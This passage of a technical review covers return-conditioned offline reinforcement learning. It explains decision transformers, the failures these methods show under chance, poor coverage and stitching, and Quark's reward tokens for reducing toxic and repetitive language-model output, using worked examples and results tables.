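The best target also depends on the game, which is a problem when one model plays many games. In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) trained a single 200-million-parameter model on 41 Atari games and had it generate its own targets. They changed the order within each step to observation, return, action, reward, so that the model learned to predict the return from the observation before predicting the action. They also rounded returns to whole numbers between −20 and 100 and gave each number its own token, so the model could predict a return the way a language model predicts a word.

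If the model simply drew a return from its predictions, it would reproduce the mixed quality of the data. Lee and colleagues therefore adjust the predicted probabilities before drawing:

adjusted p(R) is proportional to predicted p(R) × exp(κ × (R − Rlow) / (Rhigh − Rlow))

Here Rlow and Rhigh are the lowest and highest possible returns, and κ, which is set to 10, controls how strongly the formula favours high returns. Suppose the model predicts a return of 10 with probability 0.70, 40 with probability 0.29 and 70 with probability 0.01. With limits of −20 and 100, the exponential factors are about 12, 148 and 1,808, and the adjusted probabilities are 0.12, 0.62 and 0.26. The most likely target is now 40. A return of 100 still has a probability of zero, because the model assigned it zero probability in this situation.

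This is the formula Kumar and colleagues derived for choosing new targets, with β equal to 12 in the example. Lee and colleagues apply it at every step of play, so the target can rise or fall with the agent's situation. Training stays the same. Chen and colleagues had tried a similar idea in a small experiment on finding short paths through a network of 20 points. Their model learned from random walks, predicted its own returns and favoured those that meant shorter paths. Its paths were close to the shortest possible, and 15.8 per cent of them were new combinations of pieces from the training data.

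The data for the 41 games contained 4.1 billion steps from agents at every stage from beginner to expert. The model reached 126 per cent of human performance on Lee and colleagues' summary measure, compared with 101 per cent for the data. Agents trained on a single game did better than the multi-game model, which outscored behaviour cloning with the same architecture in 31 of the 41 games.

Lee and colleagues also repeated the filtering test with smaller models of 40 million parameters. The decision transformer trained on all the data did better than both a decision transformer and a cloning model trained on only the best tenth of the episodes. This is stronger evidence than the four-game test that conditioning can help a model learn from poor episodes. It does not isolate the effect of the return token, because the decision transformer also learned to predict returns and the cloning model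 did not. Training took so much compute that they ran each model only once.

### Comparisons from 2023 to 2026

Later studies often reused the nine D4RL datasets. The table gives average scores, some calculated here from the individual results. "Delayed" means that all the reward arrives at the end of the episode.

| Comparison | Rewards | Decision transformer | CQL | Cloning, best 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
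| Chen and colleagues, 2021 | Normal | 74.7 | 63.9 | – |
| Emmons and colleagues, 2021 | Normal | 74.7 (from Chen) | 80.6 | 74.0 |
| Bhargava and colleagues, 2023 | Normal | 77.5 | 83.6 | – |
| Bhargava and colleagues, 2023 | Delayed | 76.6 | 40.8 | – |
| Omori and colleagues, 2025 | Delayed | 75.4 | 40.8 | 78.2 |

*When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues, 2023) confirmed that CQL does better with normal rewards on these tasks and much worse with delayed ones. Even with normal rewards, the decision transformer did better on two robot-arm tasks with low-quality data, succeeding in 89.6 per cent of attempts compared with 35.2 per cent for CQL. CQL needed less high-quality data, reaching its best D4RL score with about the top 5 per cent of the medium-replay episodes, while the decision transformer needed about 20 per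 cent. Adding poorer episodes sometimes harmed CQL but never the decision transformer. The paper recommends the decision transformer for tasks with delayed rewards or poor data.

Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, reply that filtering handles delayed rewards just as well. If an episode earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, the return token only indicates whether the episode succeeded, and deleting the failures uses the same information. Their network, trained on the top tenth of the D4RL episodes, beat the decision transformer on seven of the nine datasets, with about half the parameters and about a third of the training time. The average scores differed by only 2.8 points, with standard deviations of about 6, so the result is stronger evidence that the methods perform equally well than that filtering is better.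 Equal performance still makes the simpler method attractive to a user who only wants the highest return. Filtering does not let the user choose among returns after training, but Omori and colleagues did not test that ability.

Some of the weakness may come from how the return enters the network. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, argue that only the latest return-to-go matters. In the three-step example, the earlier returns, 10 and 8, add only the fact that the first two rewards were 2 and −1, which the model can normally infer from the states and actions. They removed the returns from the sequence and used the latest one to scale and shift the transformer's output just before the action prediction. Their average on the nine datasets rose from 75.0 to 82.6. Hiding the older return tokens alone made almost no difference, so most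 of the gain seems to come from the scaling. Srivastava and colleagues had also found that multiplying by the command worked better than adding it to the input.

This puts the improved version ahead of the original and level with other recent variants, including one that adds a value function and averages 84.1. Wang and colleagues' table still uses the old CQL scores, so it does not show whether the new version beats a well-tuned CQL. *Decision Titan* (October 2026) describes the original decision transformer as competitive on a range of benchmarks and says it avoids many of the instabilities of learning values.

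Most of these comparisons used tasks with little randomness. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) notes that the usual robot benchmarks are deterministic and the Atari games nearly so. Bhargava and colleagues found that CQL had the advantage when they added randomness to the environment and the data were also poor.

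## 2022: where return conditioning fails in theory and in control tasks

In 2022, several research groups worked out when return-conditioned training fails. They found that it can mistake lucky outcomes for the results of good actions, that it suffers when the training data has poor coverage, that it can fail to stitch together good parts of different trajectories, and that the agent's actual return can differ from the target score. Srivastava and colleagues had warned about the role of chance in 2019, but they had not worked out how much it could harm performance.

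### A gamble that wins one time in ten

A harsher version of the earlier gambling game adds losses. The safe action always pays 5. The risky action pays 10 one time in ten and loses 10 otherwise, so its average is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8. The training data contain 1,000 episodes, half with each action:

| Action | Return | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5 | 500 |
| Risky | 10 | 50 |
| Risky | −10 | 450 |

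A user who wants the best result asks for 10, the highest return in the data. All 50 episodes with that return contain the risky action, so the model picks it every time and averages −8. A million episodes or a larger network would not help, because every episode with a return of 10 would still contain the risky action. Filtering has the same flaw, since keeping the top 5 per cent of the data selects the same 50 episodes.

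Asking for 5 would solve this problem, but the user would need to know in advance that 5 is the best achievable average. In other cases no target works. In one version of an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, two slot machines pay either 1 or nothing. The good machine pays out 90 per cent of the time and the bad one 10 per cent, but the agent that collected the data played the good machine in only 10 per cent of its episodes. Out of 100 episodes, about 9 are wins on the good machine (10 × 0.9) and 9 are wins on the bad one (90 × 0.1). An agent with a target of 1 therefore picks each machine half the time and averages 0.5, whereas always picking the good machine would average 0.9. With a target of 0, the agent almost always picks the bad machine.

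In *Dichotomy of Control*, Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) ran this example with 1,000 samples and several noise levels. At every noise level, both return conditioning and cloning the winning episodes produced an agent with no preference between the machines.

### Experiments with chance

Paster, McIlraith and Ba built three tasks for *You Can't Count on Luck* in which chance matters. In their gambling task, one action always pays 1 and the other two lose money on average. One of the losing actions averages −2.5 but pays exactly 1 half the time. The data come from an agent that chose at random, so a third of the episodes with a return of 1 contain this gamble and two thirds contain the safe action. An agent that imitates those episodes gambles a third of the time, even though 1 is the correct target, and its average return is −2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = −0.17.

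The other tasks are Connect Four against an opponent with a 20 per cent chance of neglecting the rightmost column, and a simplified 2048, a puzzle in which the player merges numbered tiles. The table shows each method's best average return across the different targets tried, out of a maximum of 1. ESPER is Paster and colleagues' method.

| Task | Decision transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
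| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The decision transformer's Connect Four result is uncertain because the paper's table gives 0.80, while its text puts the limit at 0.2, which corresponds to winning 60 per cent of the games. The decision transformer would be ahead of CQL at 0.80 but well behind it at 0.2. The results for the gambling task and 2048 do not have this discrepancy, though each is an average over only three training runs.

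In the game 2048, Paster and colleagues also varied the amount of training data. As one would expect from the gamble, the decision transformer did no better when trained on all 5 million recorded steps than on 5 per cent of them. ESPER's returns moved closer to their targets with more data.

### Labels that leave out chance

ESPER rests on a theorem about which targets an agent can reliably reach. Suppose the model has learned the data perfectly. It will then reach a target reliably if, and only if, knowing that an episode met the target does not change the probabilities of the environment's next states:

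p(next state | history) = p(next state | history, target met)

In the gamble, the chance of winning after a risky action is 0.1, but among episodes with a return of 10 it is 1. The return carries information about luck, so the equation does not hold. A label that only records which action the agent chose satisfies the equation, because it leaves the chance of winning at 0.1.

Paster and colleagues find such labels in three stages:

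1. A neural network sorts the episodes into groups. Training rewards it when the group label helps another network predict the agent's actions, and penalises it when the label helps to predict the next state.
2. A further network estimates the average return of each group.
3. A policy trains in the usual way, with this average in place of the return that each episode actually earned.

The penalty alone would favour putting all the episodes into one group, since a constant label contains no information about luck. Requiring the groups to help predict the actions prevents this. In the gamble, the method should find a safe group with an average return of 5 and a risky group with an average return of −8. The highest available target is then 5, which leads to the safe action. Schmidhuber had suggested expected rewards as labels in 2019, and ESPER estimates them for whole patterns of behaviour.

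The repair requires training a reasonably good model of how the environment responds. Its two opposing training goals make the result sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. The same data can also support many different groupings, so performance can vary from run to run.

Yang and colleagues also object that ESPER removes information about random changes of state but does not deal with random rewards. Their second objection is that ESPER still conditions on a number, so it can mix up behaviours with the same average return. If driving left and driving right around a tree both average 5, an agent with a target of 5 cannot tell which manoeuvre to continue.

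Their own method replaces the return with z, a learned summary of what happens later in the episode. Training minimises the average of

−Σ log π(action | history, state, z)

under two constraints: once the history, state and action are known, z must have zero mutual information with the next reward and with the next state. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The summary can therefore describe what the agent will do, but not whether it will be lucky.

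Yang and colleagues explain why a simpler limit on z, a KL penalty on all the information it carries about the future, does not solve the problem. A strong penalty also removes information about the agent's actions, so the policy can't learn distinct behaviours, while a weak penalty leaves information about luck in z.

Users cannot specify a learned summary z by hand, so the method trains a value function V(z) to predict the average return for each z. It then draws many possible summaries and gives the policy the one with the highest predicted return. Yang and colleagues prove that this prediction is correct if the constraints hold, the data match the environment and the networks make no errors. Under these conditions, z contains no information about luck, so recorded episodes with the same z have the same distribution as the episodes the policy will produce with that z. In practice, the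 method replaces the exact constraints with a penalty, so the guarantee applies only approximately.

In the slot-machine test, the method came close to the best possible average at every noise level. Yang and colleagues also tested it on FrozenLake, where an agent slips sideways while crossing ice. When 30 per cent of the recorded agent's actions were random, their method and the decision transformer performed similarly. At 50 per cent, their method did better however slippery the ice was, and at 70 per cent, the decision transformer had little advantage over plain imitation. In several simulated robot tasks with added noise, their method generally beat the decision transformer, and its advantage was larger on harder tasks such as controlling a humanoid.

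### Repeated rounds do not remove luck

Upside-down reinforcement learning collects new data after every round, but this does not guarantee that later rounds will correct the mistakes of earlier ones. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets*, by Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, including Schmidhuber and Srivastava, gives a counterexample.

The environment has two places, A and B. The agent starts in A, takes one action and stops. Half the commands are to end in A and half are to end in B. The action "stay" leaves the agent in A with probability 0.6 and takes it to B with probability 0.4. The action "move" has the opposite probabilities. The best agent always chooses the action that matches its command, and it succeeds 60 per cent of the time.

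Now suppose this best agent collects 100 episodes for the next round of training. Because the commands are equally common, it chooses each action 50 times:

| Action | Ends in A | Ends in B |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 30 | 20 |
| Move | 20 | 30 |

Relabelling replaces each command with the place where the agent ended up. If the agent correctly chose "move" to reach B but stayed in A by bad luck, the episode becomes an example of choosing "move" to reach A. Of the 50 episodes that ended in A, 30 contain "stay" and 20 contain "move". The new policy therefore chooses "stay" only 60 per cent of the time when told to end in A. Its success rate falls from 0.60 to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, and further rounds do not change it.

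"Diverge" in the paper's title therefore means that the policy settles away from the best one, not that its numbers grow without limit. The paper also proves more generally that repeated relabelling cannot converge to the best policy if, with one step left, two commands have no best action in common but every action has some chance of fulfilling either command. The proof covers a simplified algorithm without the replay buffer's bias toward high returns. It is written for commands to reach a state, which can include commands to achieve a return if the state also contains the total reward so far.

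Small amounts of noise are less harmful. Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* that upside-down reinforcement learning finds the best policy in deterministic environments and, under certain conditions, stays close to it in nearly deterministic ones. In environments with more randomness, a tiny change in the transition probabilities can abruptly change how often the agent reaches its goal. Their analysis treats the decision transformer as essentially one round of this method. They say the same instability affects the online decision transformer, a later version that keeps learning from its own episodes. Their proofs assume a finite environment, unlimited data and a policy without approximation errors, so a trained neural network may do worse.

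### How much coverage the method needs

Brandfonbrener and colleagues combine chance and coverage in one theorem. It applies to episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and assumes unlimited data and a model that learns them perfectly. Three conditions must hold:

- **Return coverage.** From every starting state, at least a fraction α of the recorded episodes earned exactly the target return.
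- **Nearly deterministic dynamics.** After any action in any state, the reward or the next state differs from its usual value with probability at most ε. The starting state can be random.
- **Consistent targets.** After each step, the target falls by the reward just received, as in upside-down reinforcement learning and the decision transformer.

The average shortfall then satisfies

average target − average obtained return ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

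The factor ε measures how often the environment produces an unusual outcome, or surprise. H² appears because a surprise can occur at any of the H steps and can reduce the return by up to H points. The term 1/α makes rare targets riskier. If one episode in ten earned the target and one in a thousand of all episodes did so through a surprise, 1 per cent of the examples for that target are misleading. If only one episode in a hundred earned the target, the same surprises make up 10 per cent of the examples. The 2 accounts for surprises when the trained agent acts.

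With H = 10, ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 0.001 × 12 × 100 = 1.2 points out of a possible 10. With α = 0.01, the bound rises to 10.2, which is more than the highest possible return, so it guarantees nothing. The same is true in the gamble. Rescaling the payoffs so that a loss counts as 0 and a win as 1 gives H = 1, ε = 0.1 and α = 0.05. The bound is then 2.2, although the highest possible return is 1, and the actual shortfall is 0.9.

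If the environment is completely deterministic, ε is zero, and so is the shortfall as long as the data contain the target. A user who asks for the best achievable return from each starting state will then get it, but this guarantee assumes unlimited data. For limited data, Brandfonbrener and colleagues derive a second bound, which multiplies the effect of the network's prediction errors by 1/α. The model can therefore predict actions well on average and still fail on a rare target. Halving the part of the bound that depends on the amount of data takes 16 times as many episodes, and they do not know whether a better analysis could improve that rate.

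Coverage can become extremely small even when nothing in the environment is random. Another of their examples amounts to a choice between two machines with buttons. Each correct press earns 1 point on machine A and half a point on machine B. After a wrong press, the agent earns nothing more. The recorded agent pressed correctly 10 per cent of the time on machine A and half the time on machine B. Machine A is better for an agent that always presses correctly.

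Suppose the user asks for 5 points. Five correct presses in a row on machine A have a probability of 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. Ten on machine B have a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. Nearly all the episodes with 5 points therefore come from machine B, so the model learns to choose it. In an episode of 20 steps, only targets above 10 points clearly indicate machine A, but fewer than one recorded episode in 20 billion would reach them. A method that learns action values can do without such an episode because it can calculate the value of repeating good presses from examples of individual presses and their results.

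Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with a simulated point that moves around a flat surface with a goal region in the centre. The recorded point wandered at random with a drift towards the top right. They trained on the same kind of movement with three different rewards:

| Reward | Effect on the returns in the data | Result for return-conditioned methods |
|---|---|---|
| Higher the closer the point is to the goal | Returns vary gradually | Performed well, though behind implicit Q-learning |
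| 1 inside the goal, 0 elsewhere | Few episodes earn anything | Struggled |
| 1 inside the goal, −1 in a ring around it | Few, if any, episodes have a positive return | Did not achieve positive returns |

Implicit Q-learning learns action values from fixed data. The comparison suggests that developers who can choose the reward can get better coverage from one that also distinguishes between partial successes. New episodes can also help if the agent sometimes earns higher returns than those in the data.

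Value-based methods can do without high-return episodes, but they need enough examples of the states and actions along a good route. With only 25 human demonstrations of a robot hand turning a pen, the decision transformer beat both value-based methods tested. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues used 5,000 expert episodes of the same task instead, the value-based methods recovered. The group recommends return conditioning for nearly deterministic tasks with good data.

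### Combining two episodes

Stitching takes good parts of different episodes and joins them. Suppose a delivery robot has recorded two trips, and only a visit to the market earns a reward:

- home → bridge → dead end, with a return of 0
- station → bridge → market, with a return of 1

The best trip from home is home → bridge → market. The two recordings together cover this route, but neither contains all of it.

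Return conditioning labels each step with the return-to-go of its episode. The step from home to the bridge is labeled 0 because that trip ended at the dead end. If the user asks for a return of 1 from home, the data contain no example to follow. If the user asks for 0, the robot goes to the bridge and then, with the target still at 0, to the dead end. More copies of the two trips would not change this.

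A value-based method calculates the value of an action from the next state:

Q(state, action) = reward + highest Q(next state, next action)

From the second trip, the method learns that going from the bridge to the market is worth 1, so the best action at the bridge is worth 1 regardless of how the robot got there. Going from home to the bridge earns 0 immediately but leads to a state worth 1, so it is also worth 1. Passing values back in this way is called dynamic programming, and it combines the episodes at the bridge, the state they share.

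Raising the target to 1 at the bridge could help a network whose input is only the current state, because the second trip shows what to do there. It might not help a decision transformer, whose input also shows that the robot came from home. In the data, every trip from home to the bridge continued to the dead end. The history that helped the decision transformer in Atari can therefore make stitching harder.

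Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested whether neural networks can nevertheless stitch by generalising. They added a wall to their simulated surface and recorded some paths from the start towards the top and others from the left side to the goal. The simple network from RvS, which sees only the current state, did almost as well as the value-based methods. The decision transformer failed completely and continued to the top, as every recorded path from the start had.

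They then added paths that began at the start and went right, away from the goal. The RvS network failed too, doing no better than cloning the best episodes. It had succeeded earlier by following the most common path until it happened to reach a state where the data showed the way to the goal. Chen and colleagues' decision transformer had found some new combinations of paths in a small network of points, so stitching is possible, but these experiments show that it is unreliable.

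Most fixes bring back value estimates. The Q-learning Decision Transformer of 2022 adds dynamic programming to the decision transformer. In the delivery example, one could use value estimates to relabel each step with its reward plus the value of the next state. The step from home to the bridge would then have the label 1, while the one from the bridge to the dead end would keep the label 0. A target of 1 would lead the robot to the bridge. A network that sees only the current state would send it on to the market, but one that reads the whole history would still have to generalise from the trip that began at the station.

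Guarantees for value-based methods usually assume Bellman completeness, which means the chosen type of network can represent the result of every step of dynamic programming. When this assumption fails, errors in one value estimate can spread to others. *Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023) tries to avoid the assumption by combining return-conditioned training with a learned model of the environment, which can connect episodes in simulation.

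Correcting for luck does not automatically solve this problem. Yang and colleagues say that their method treats chance separately but still falls short at stitching.

### Target and obtained return

In many uses, a person wants a particular score, not the highest one. A computer opponent that is slightly worse than the human player may be more fun than one that always wins. For such uses, it matters how closely the obtained return matches the target across the whole range of possible targets.

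*Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (Tanaka, Abe and colleagues, 2024) makes this the training problem. The aim is to have a single model minimise the absolute error

|target return − sum of the rewards obtained|

for the targets that users request. This is a stricter test than the correlations in earlier papers. Suppose an agent gets returns of 40, 60 and 80 when the targets are 20, 60 and 100. The correlation is perfect, but the average absolute error is about 13 points. The agent responds to the target in the right direction but not strongly enough.

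Tanaka and colleagues state that the decision transformer was designed to align the actual return with the target return but cannot do so. The model relies on self-attention to pass the target to its action prediction along with all the past states and actions, so it may neglect the target, much as Srivastava and colleagues' first networks ignored the command.

The claim conflicts with the nearly perfect matches that Chen and colleagues found in Pong and two robot tasks, though differences in the data and the targets may explain part of the conflict. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes cases in which the obtained return closely follows the target up to about the highest return in the data, then drops sharply as the target rises further. The drop depends on the quality of the data and the design of the network, which helps explain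 why Chen and colleagues could exceed the best recorded return in Seaquest. Removing the poor episodes before training is a simple remedy, but the model can then no longer match low and middling targets.

The four weaknesses can all contribute to the gap. In the gamble, a model given a target of 10 perfectly copies the episodes with that return, yet it averages −8. Making the return token more influential cannot fix that error. ESPER can, because it changes what the number means. Paster and colleagues found that, in their tasks, ESPER obtained returns close to its targets as long as the targets lay within the range of its training labels. This is especially useful when nobody can test different targets in the real environment first.

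Researchers were still working on these problems in 2025 and 2026. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) looks for improvements with mathematical guarantees. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) proposes using action values to guide the alignment between the target and the agent's behaviour.

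## 2022: Quark brings reward tokens to language models

The decision transformer took its network from language modelling, where labels were already in use. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on texts that each began with a control code, a label for the kind of text that follows. In 2022, Quark also put a label at the front of the input, but used it to represent a score.

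### Control codes in CTRL

CTRL's codes cost almost nothing to produce, because they came from the sources of its 140 gigabytes of training text. Wikipedia articles, Amazon reviews and posts from a horror forum each had their own code. If c is the code, the training loss is the sum of

−log p(next token | earlier tokens, c)

over the text. This is the loss of return-conditioned training with a code in place of the return. Given the opening words "A knife", the model wrote about a terrified woman and a spider under the code for horror, and recommended a kitchen tool under the code for reviews.

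A second code could specify CTRL's output further. After "Reviews Rating: 5.0", the model generated praise for a hair product, and after "Reviews Rating: 1.0", it generated a complaint about a flimsy case. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) used high and low ratings in this way to steer CTRL towards positive or negative text.

A rating in the prompt records what a customer thought of a product, even though it looks like a target score for the text. A clear, useful complaint and a rambling one can both carry a rating of 1.0. Steering a model toward better text requires labels that score the text itself.

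### How Quark works

Quark, short for Quantized Reward Konditioning, trains an existing language model to drop a habit such as writing abuse or repeating itself. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, describe a loop that runs as follows:

1. The original model writes a continuation of each training prompt. A reward function scores the continuations, and the algorithm stores them in a pool with their prompts and scores.
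2. The algorithm sorts the whole pool by score and cuts it into K bands of equal size. Each band has its own reward token, from r1 for the lowest scores to rK for the highest.
3. The model trains on texts from all the bands, with the band's token in front of the prompt.
4. The model writes new continuations with rK in front of every prompt. These join the old ones in the pool, and the algorithm returns to step 2.

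After training, the user also puts rK in front of the prompt. Training maximises the average, over all bands and the texts in them, of

log p(y | x, r_k) − β × Σ KL(p0(next token | x, y so far), p(next token | x, y so far, r_k))

Here x is the prompt, y is the continuation, r_k is the token for y's band, p is the model in training and p0 is the original model. The sum covers every position in y. The first term trains the model to predict y from x and r_k. The second is a KL penalty.

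RLHF measures the divergence of the new model from the base model, while Quark measures it in the opposite direction. This changes where training ends. For a sufficiently flexible model, the best probability of each next token under Quark's objective is

(share of the token in the band + β × original probability) / (1 + β)

With β at its usual setting of 0.05, this is a blend of about 95 per cent top band and 5 per cent original model. Suppose the original model assigns a swear word a probability of 0.20 at some point in a sentence, and the word never appears there in the top band. Its probability falls to about 0.01 and no lower. RLHF multiplies the original probability by exp(reward / β), so a low enough reward can push it arbitrarily close to zero.

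### What Quark borrowed and changed

Lu and colleagues followed the decision transformer in showing the model a reward before the text that earned it. They added an exploration step, in which the model generates new training data, and treated a whole continuation as one action with one reward.

The KL penalty comes from work with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers were using for RLHF. PPO raises the probability of outputs that score better than expected, which requires a second network to predict the expected score. Quark doesn't use that network and relies on the bands to handle variation in the rewards. Its penalty is also more exact, because Quark calculates the divergence over the whole vocabulary at each position, whereas the PPO version estimates it from the tokens the model generated.

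Quark's reward tokens take their form from control codes. Each token is a new entry in the model's vocabulary with its own learned vector. A developer who wants to release the model without its worst behaviour can delete the vectors for the lowest reward bands. Lu and colleagues expect this to reduce misuse but not fully prevent it.

### Why bands replace raw scores

Suppose ten continuations score 0.20, 0.55, 0.90, 0.92, 0.93, 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, where 1 means harmless. With five bands, the top one contains 0.98 and 0.99, and the bottom one contains 0.20 and 0.55.

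The bands depend only on the order of the scores, so adding ten to every score would leave them unchanged. This is convenient because the scale of a reward model is arbitrary. The bands are also equal in size, which gives every token the same number of examples. A user therefore cannot request a score that the pool does not contain, as they could with a numerical target.

Reward tokens are less precise than numerical scores. In the example, r5 covers a range of 0.01 and r1 a range of 0.35, and nobody can ask for exactly 0.93. The tokens also change meaning during training. As better texts enter the pool, a continuation that was in the top band may drop into a lower one, and r5 comes to stand for higher scores.

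Quark sorts the texts for all prompts together, so texts from prompts that seldom provoke abuse tend to fill more of the top band. Prompts that often provoke abuse may then have few top-band examples, although such examples would help most there. Kumar and colleagues avoid this problem in control tasks with advantage labels, which compare an action's result with the result expected in that situation.

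### The toxicity test

Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2 large on 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to draw offensive continuations. The reward came from Perspective API, a Google service that rates how rude or disrespectful a comment is, and they divided the reward scores into five bands. In the test, each model wrote 25 continuations for each of 10,000 other, nontoxic prompts.

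The table gives the probability that at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic. Perplexity measures how badly a larger GPT-2 model predicted the text, so lower values suggest more fluent writing. DAPT trains GPT-2 further on non-toxic text, and DExperts steers GPT-2 as it generates text, using one model trained on desirable text and another trained on undesirable text. The last two columns show results on prompts for short stories, which were not used in training.

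| Model | Toxic, main test | Perplexity | Toxic, story prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.520 | 11.31 | 0.610 | 12.99 |
| DAPT | 0.360 | 31.21 | 0.363 | 38.11 |
| DExperts | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.156 | 42.53 |
| PPO | 0.044 | 14.27 | 0.048 | 15.49 |
| Quark | 0.035 | 12.47 | 0.018 | 14.49 |

Quark and PPO both cut toxicity by more than 90% with only a small rise in perplexity. Both had an advantage over the other methods because they trained on scores from the same service used to evaluate the results.

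Quark's lead over PPO is less certain. With 10,000 prompts, a difference of 0.009 is unlikely to come from the choice of prompts alone, but a second training run could change either figure. Lu and colleagues say they lacked the computing resources to repeat their experiments enough times for reliable error bars.

Human raters compared pairs of texts for 100 prompts in each test. On the main test, Quark tied with PPO, with raters judging each method's text less toxic in 12 per cent of comparisons. Lu and colleagues nevertheless write that raters found Quark less toxic than every other method. On the story prompts, raters judged Quark's text less toxic in 15 per cent of comparisons and PPO's in 8 per cent. In both tests, they judged Quark's text more fluent more often than PPO's.

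### Sentiment and repetition

For the sentiment test, a classifier trained on film reviews supplied the reward. The model had to continue a negative opening in a positive tone, or the reverse.

| Model | Positive continuations of negative prompts | Positive continuations of positive prompts, when the aim is negative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0% | 99.1% |
| CTRL | 18.9% | 79.1% |
| PPO | 43.1% | 32.2% |
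| Quark | 46.6% | 27.5% |

Quark's text was again slightly more fluent than PPO's. The large gap between CTRL and Quark shows how much better a label works when the model is trained for the property being tested, though CTRL was also a different model built for general use. Even with Quark, no more than half of the continuations of negative prompts were positive, compared with 95 per cent for neutral prompts.

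The repetition test used the smaller GPT-2 base, text from Wikipedia and eight bands. A version of GPT-2 with ordinary fine-tuning continued the biography of an air force officer by promoting him to lieutenant colonel every year from 1951 to 1963. To discourage this, Lu and colleagues rewarded variety:

reward = (1 − repeated pairs) × (1 − repeated triples) × (1 − repeated runs of four)

Each term is the share of word sequences of that length that repeat earlier ones. If 20, 10 and 5 per cent are repeats, the reward is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.68. The ordinary model scored 0.04 and Quark scored 0.35. Unlikelihood training, which directly lowers the probability of repeated tokens, scored 0.61, and combining it with Quark raised the score to 0.67. Raters gave the combination 3.87 out of 5 for overall quality, compared with 3.00 for unlikelihood training alone and 2.77 for Quark alone. When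 a programmer can write the correction directly into the training loss, a reward token seems to work best as an addition to it.

### What happens when parts of the method change

Lu and colleagues varied Quark's settings on the toxicity task. More bands led to lower toxicity, because the best ninth of a pool has a higher average score than the best third. The text also moved further from the original model and became slightly less fluent. A larger β had the opposite effect, making the text more fluent but slightly more toxic.

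The KL penalty made little difference. The toxic probability was 0.031 and the perplexity 13.29 without it, 0.035 and 12.72 with the exact penalty, and 0.038 and 13.86 with the PPO-style estimate. Training on all the bands may therefore account for much of the text's fluency.

The strongest evidence for this comes from a version that trained on the top band alone:

| New samples come from | Trains on | Toxic probability | Perplexity | Diversity |
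|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with the top token | All bands | 0.035 | 12.72 | 0.79 |
| Model with the top token | Top band only | 0.014 | 21.92 | 0.43 |
| Original model | All bands | 0.183 | 12.53 | 0.78 |

Diversity is the number of different word pairs divided by the length of the text. Training on only the highest-reward band reduced toxicity further but made the text repetitive and much less fluent. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the few texts it saw. The lower-reward bands probably help by giving the model more text from which to learn ordinary language.

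Another version trained on the top band without a token, and its toxic probability was 0.146. A token that never varies carries no information, so in theory this version should match the second row of the table. The gap probably reflects some other difference between the runs, so the comparison is a weak test of the token. There is better evidence that the model follows its tokens. When it was prompted with each token in turn, toxicity fell steadily from the lowest token to the highest at every stage of training.

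### Why repeated rounds sharpen the result

In the third row of the table, every new sample came from the original model. The pool grew but did not improve, and the toxic probability stayed at 0.183, about five times as high as when the model explored with the top token. More exploration within the same 8,000 training steps also lowered toxicity and increased diversity.

The three-reply example shows why. If the model's new replies replace the old data, a second round of conditioning on "high" again multiplies each reply's probability by its chance of a high mark. The probabilities of the vague, decent and excellent replies change from 0.22, 0.44 and 0.33 to about 0.04, 0.36 and 0.60. After t rounds, each reply's probability is proportional to its original probability times its chance of a high mark raised to the power t. The excellent reply reaches 0.79 after three rounds and 0.95 after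 five.

The formula also gives the size of each gain. One round raises the average chance of a high mark by the variance of that chance divided by its average. At the start the variance is 0.062 and the average is 0.27, so the first round raises the average by 0.23, to 0.50. Later rounds gain less because the replies become more alike, and progress stops when every remaining reply has the same chance of a high mark.

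Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this result in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. They studied a model that is repeatedly trained on whichever of its own outputs people prefer. If people choose from a large enough set of outputs, with probability proportional to exp(reward), t rounds of training give the same distribution as RLHF with a KL penalty of weight 1/t. The penalty shrinks with every round, and in the limit the model produces only outputs with the highest reward. Repeated conditioning likewise approaches plain maximisation and can lose diversity as a result.

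These results assume that the model trains only on its newest outputs. Quark keeps its old pool, so they apply to it only approximately. If the second round of the example mixes equal numbers of old and new replies, the probabilities become about 0.11, 0.39 and 0.51, a smaller change in the same direction. Ferbach and colleagues found that adding original data in every round keeps the model within a limited distance of where it started, while the reward still ends up higher than at the beginning. Quark's KL penalty also limits how far the model moves. Re-sorting the pool pushes the model further, because a text needs a higher reward to enter the top band as good texts accumulate.

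*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) extends the analysis to selection by a score that differs from what users want. The users' expected reward still rises in a round if the score and the users' reward are positively correlated across the model's outputs. Otherwise, the expected reward may oscillate and stay below its maximum.

### Later comparisons

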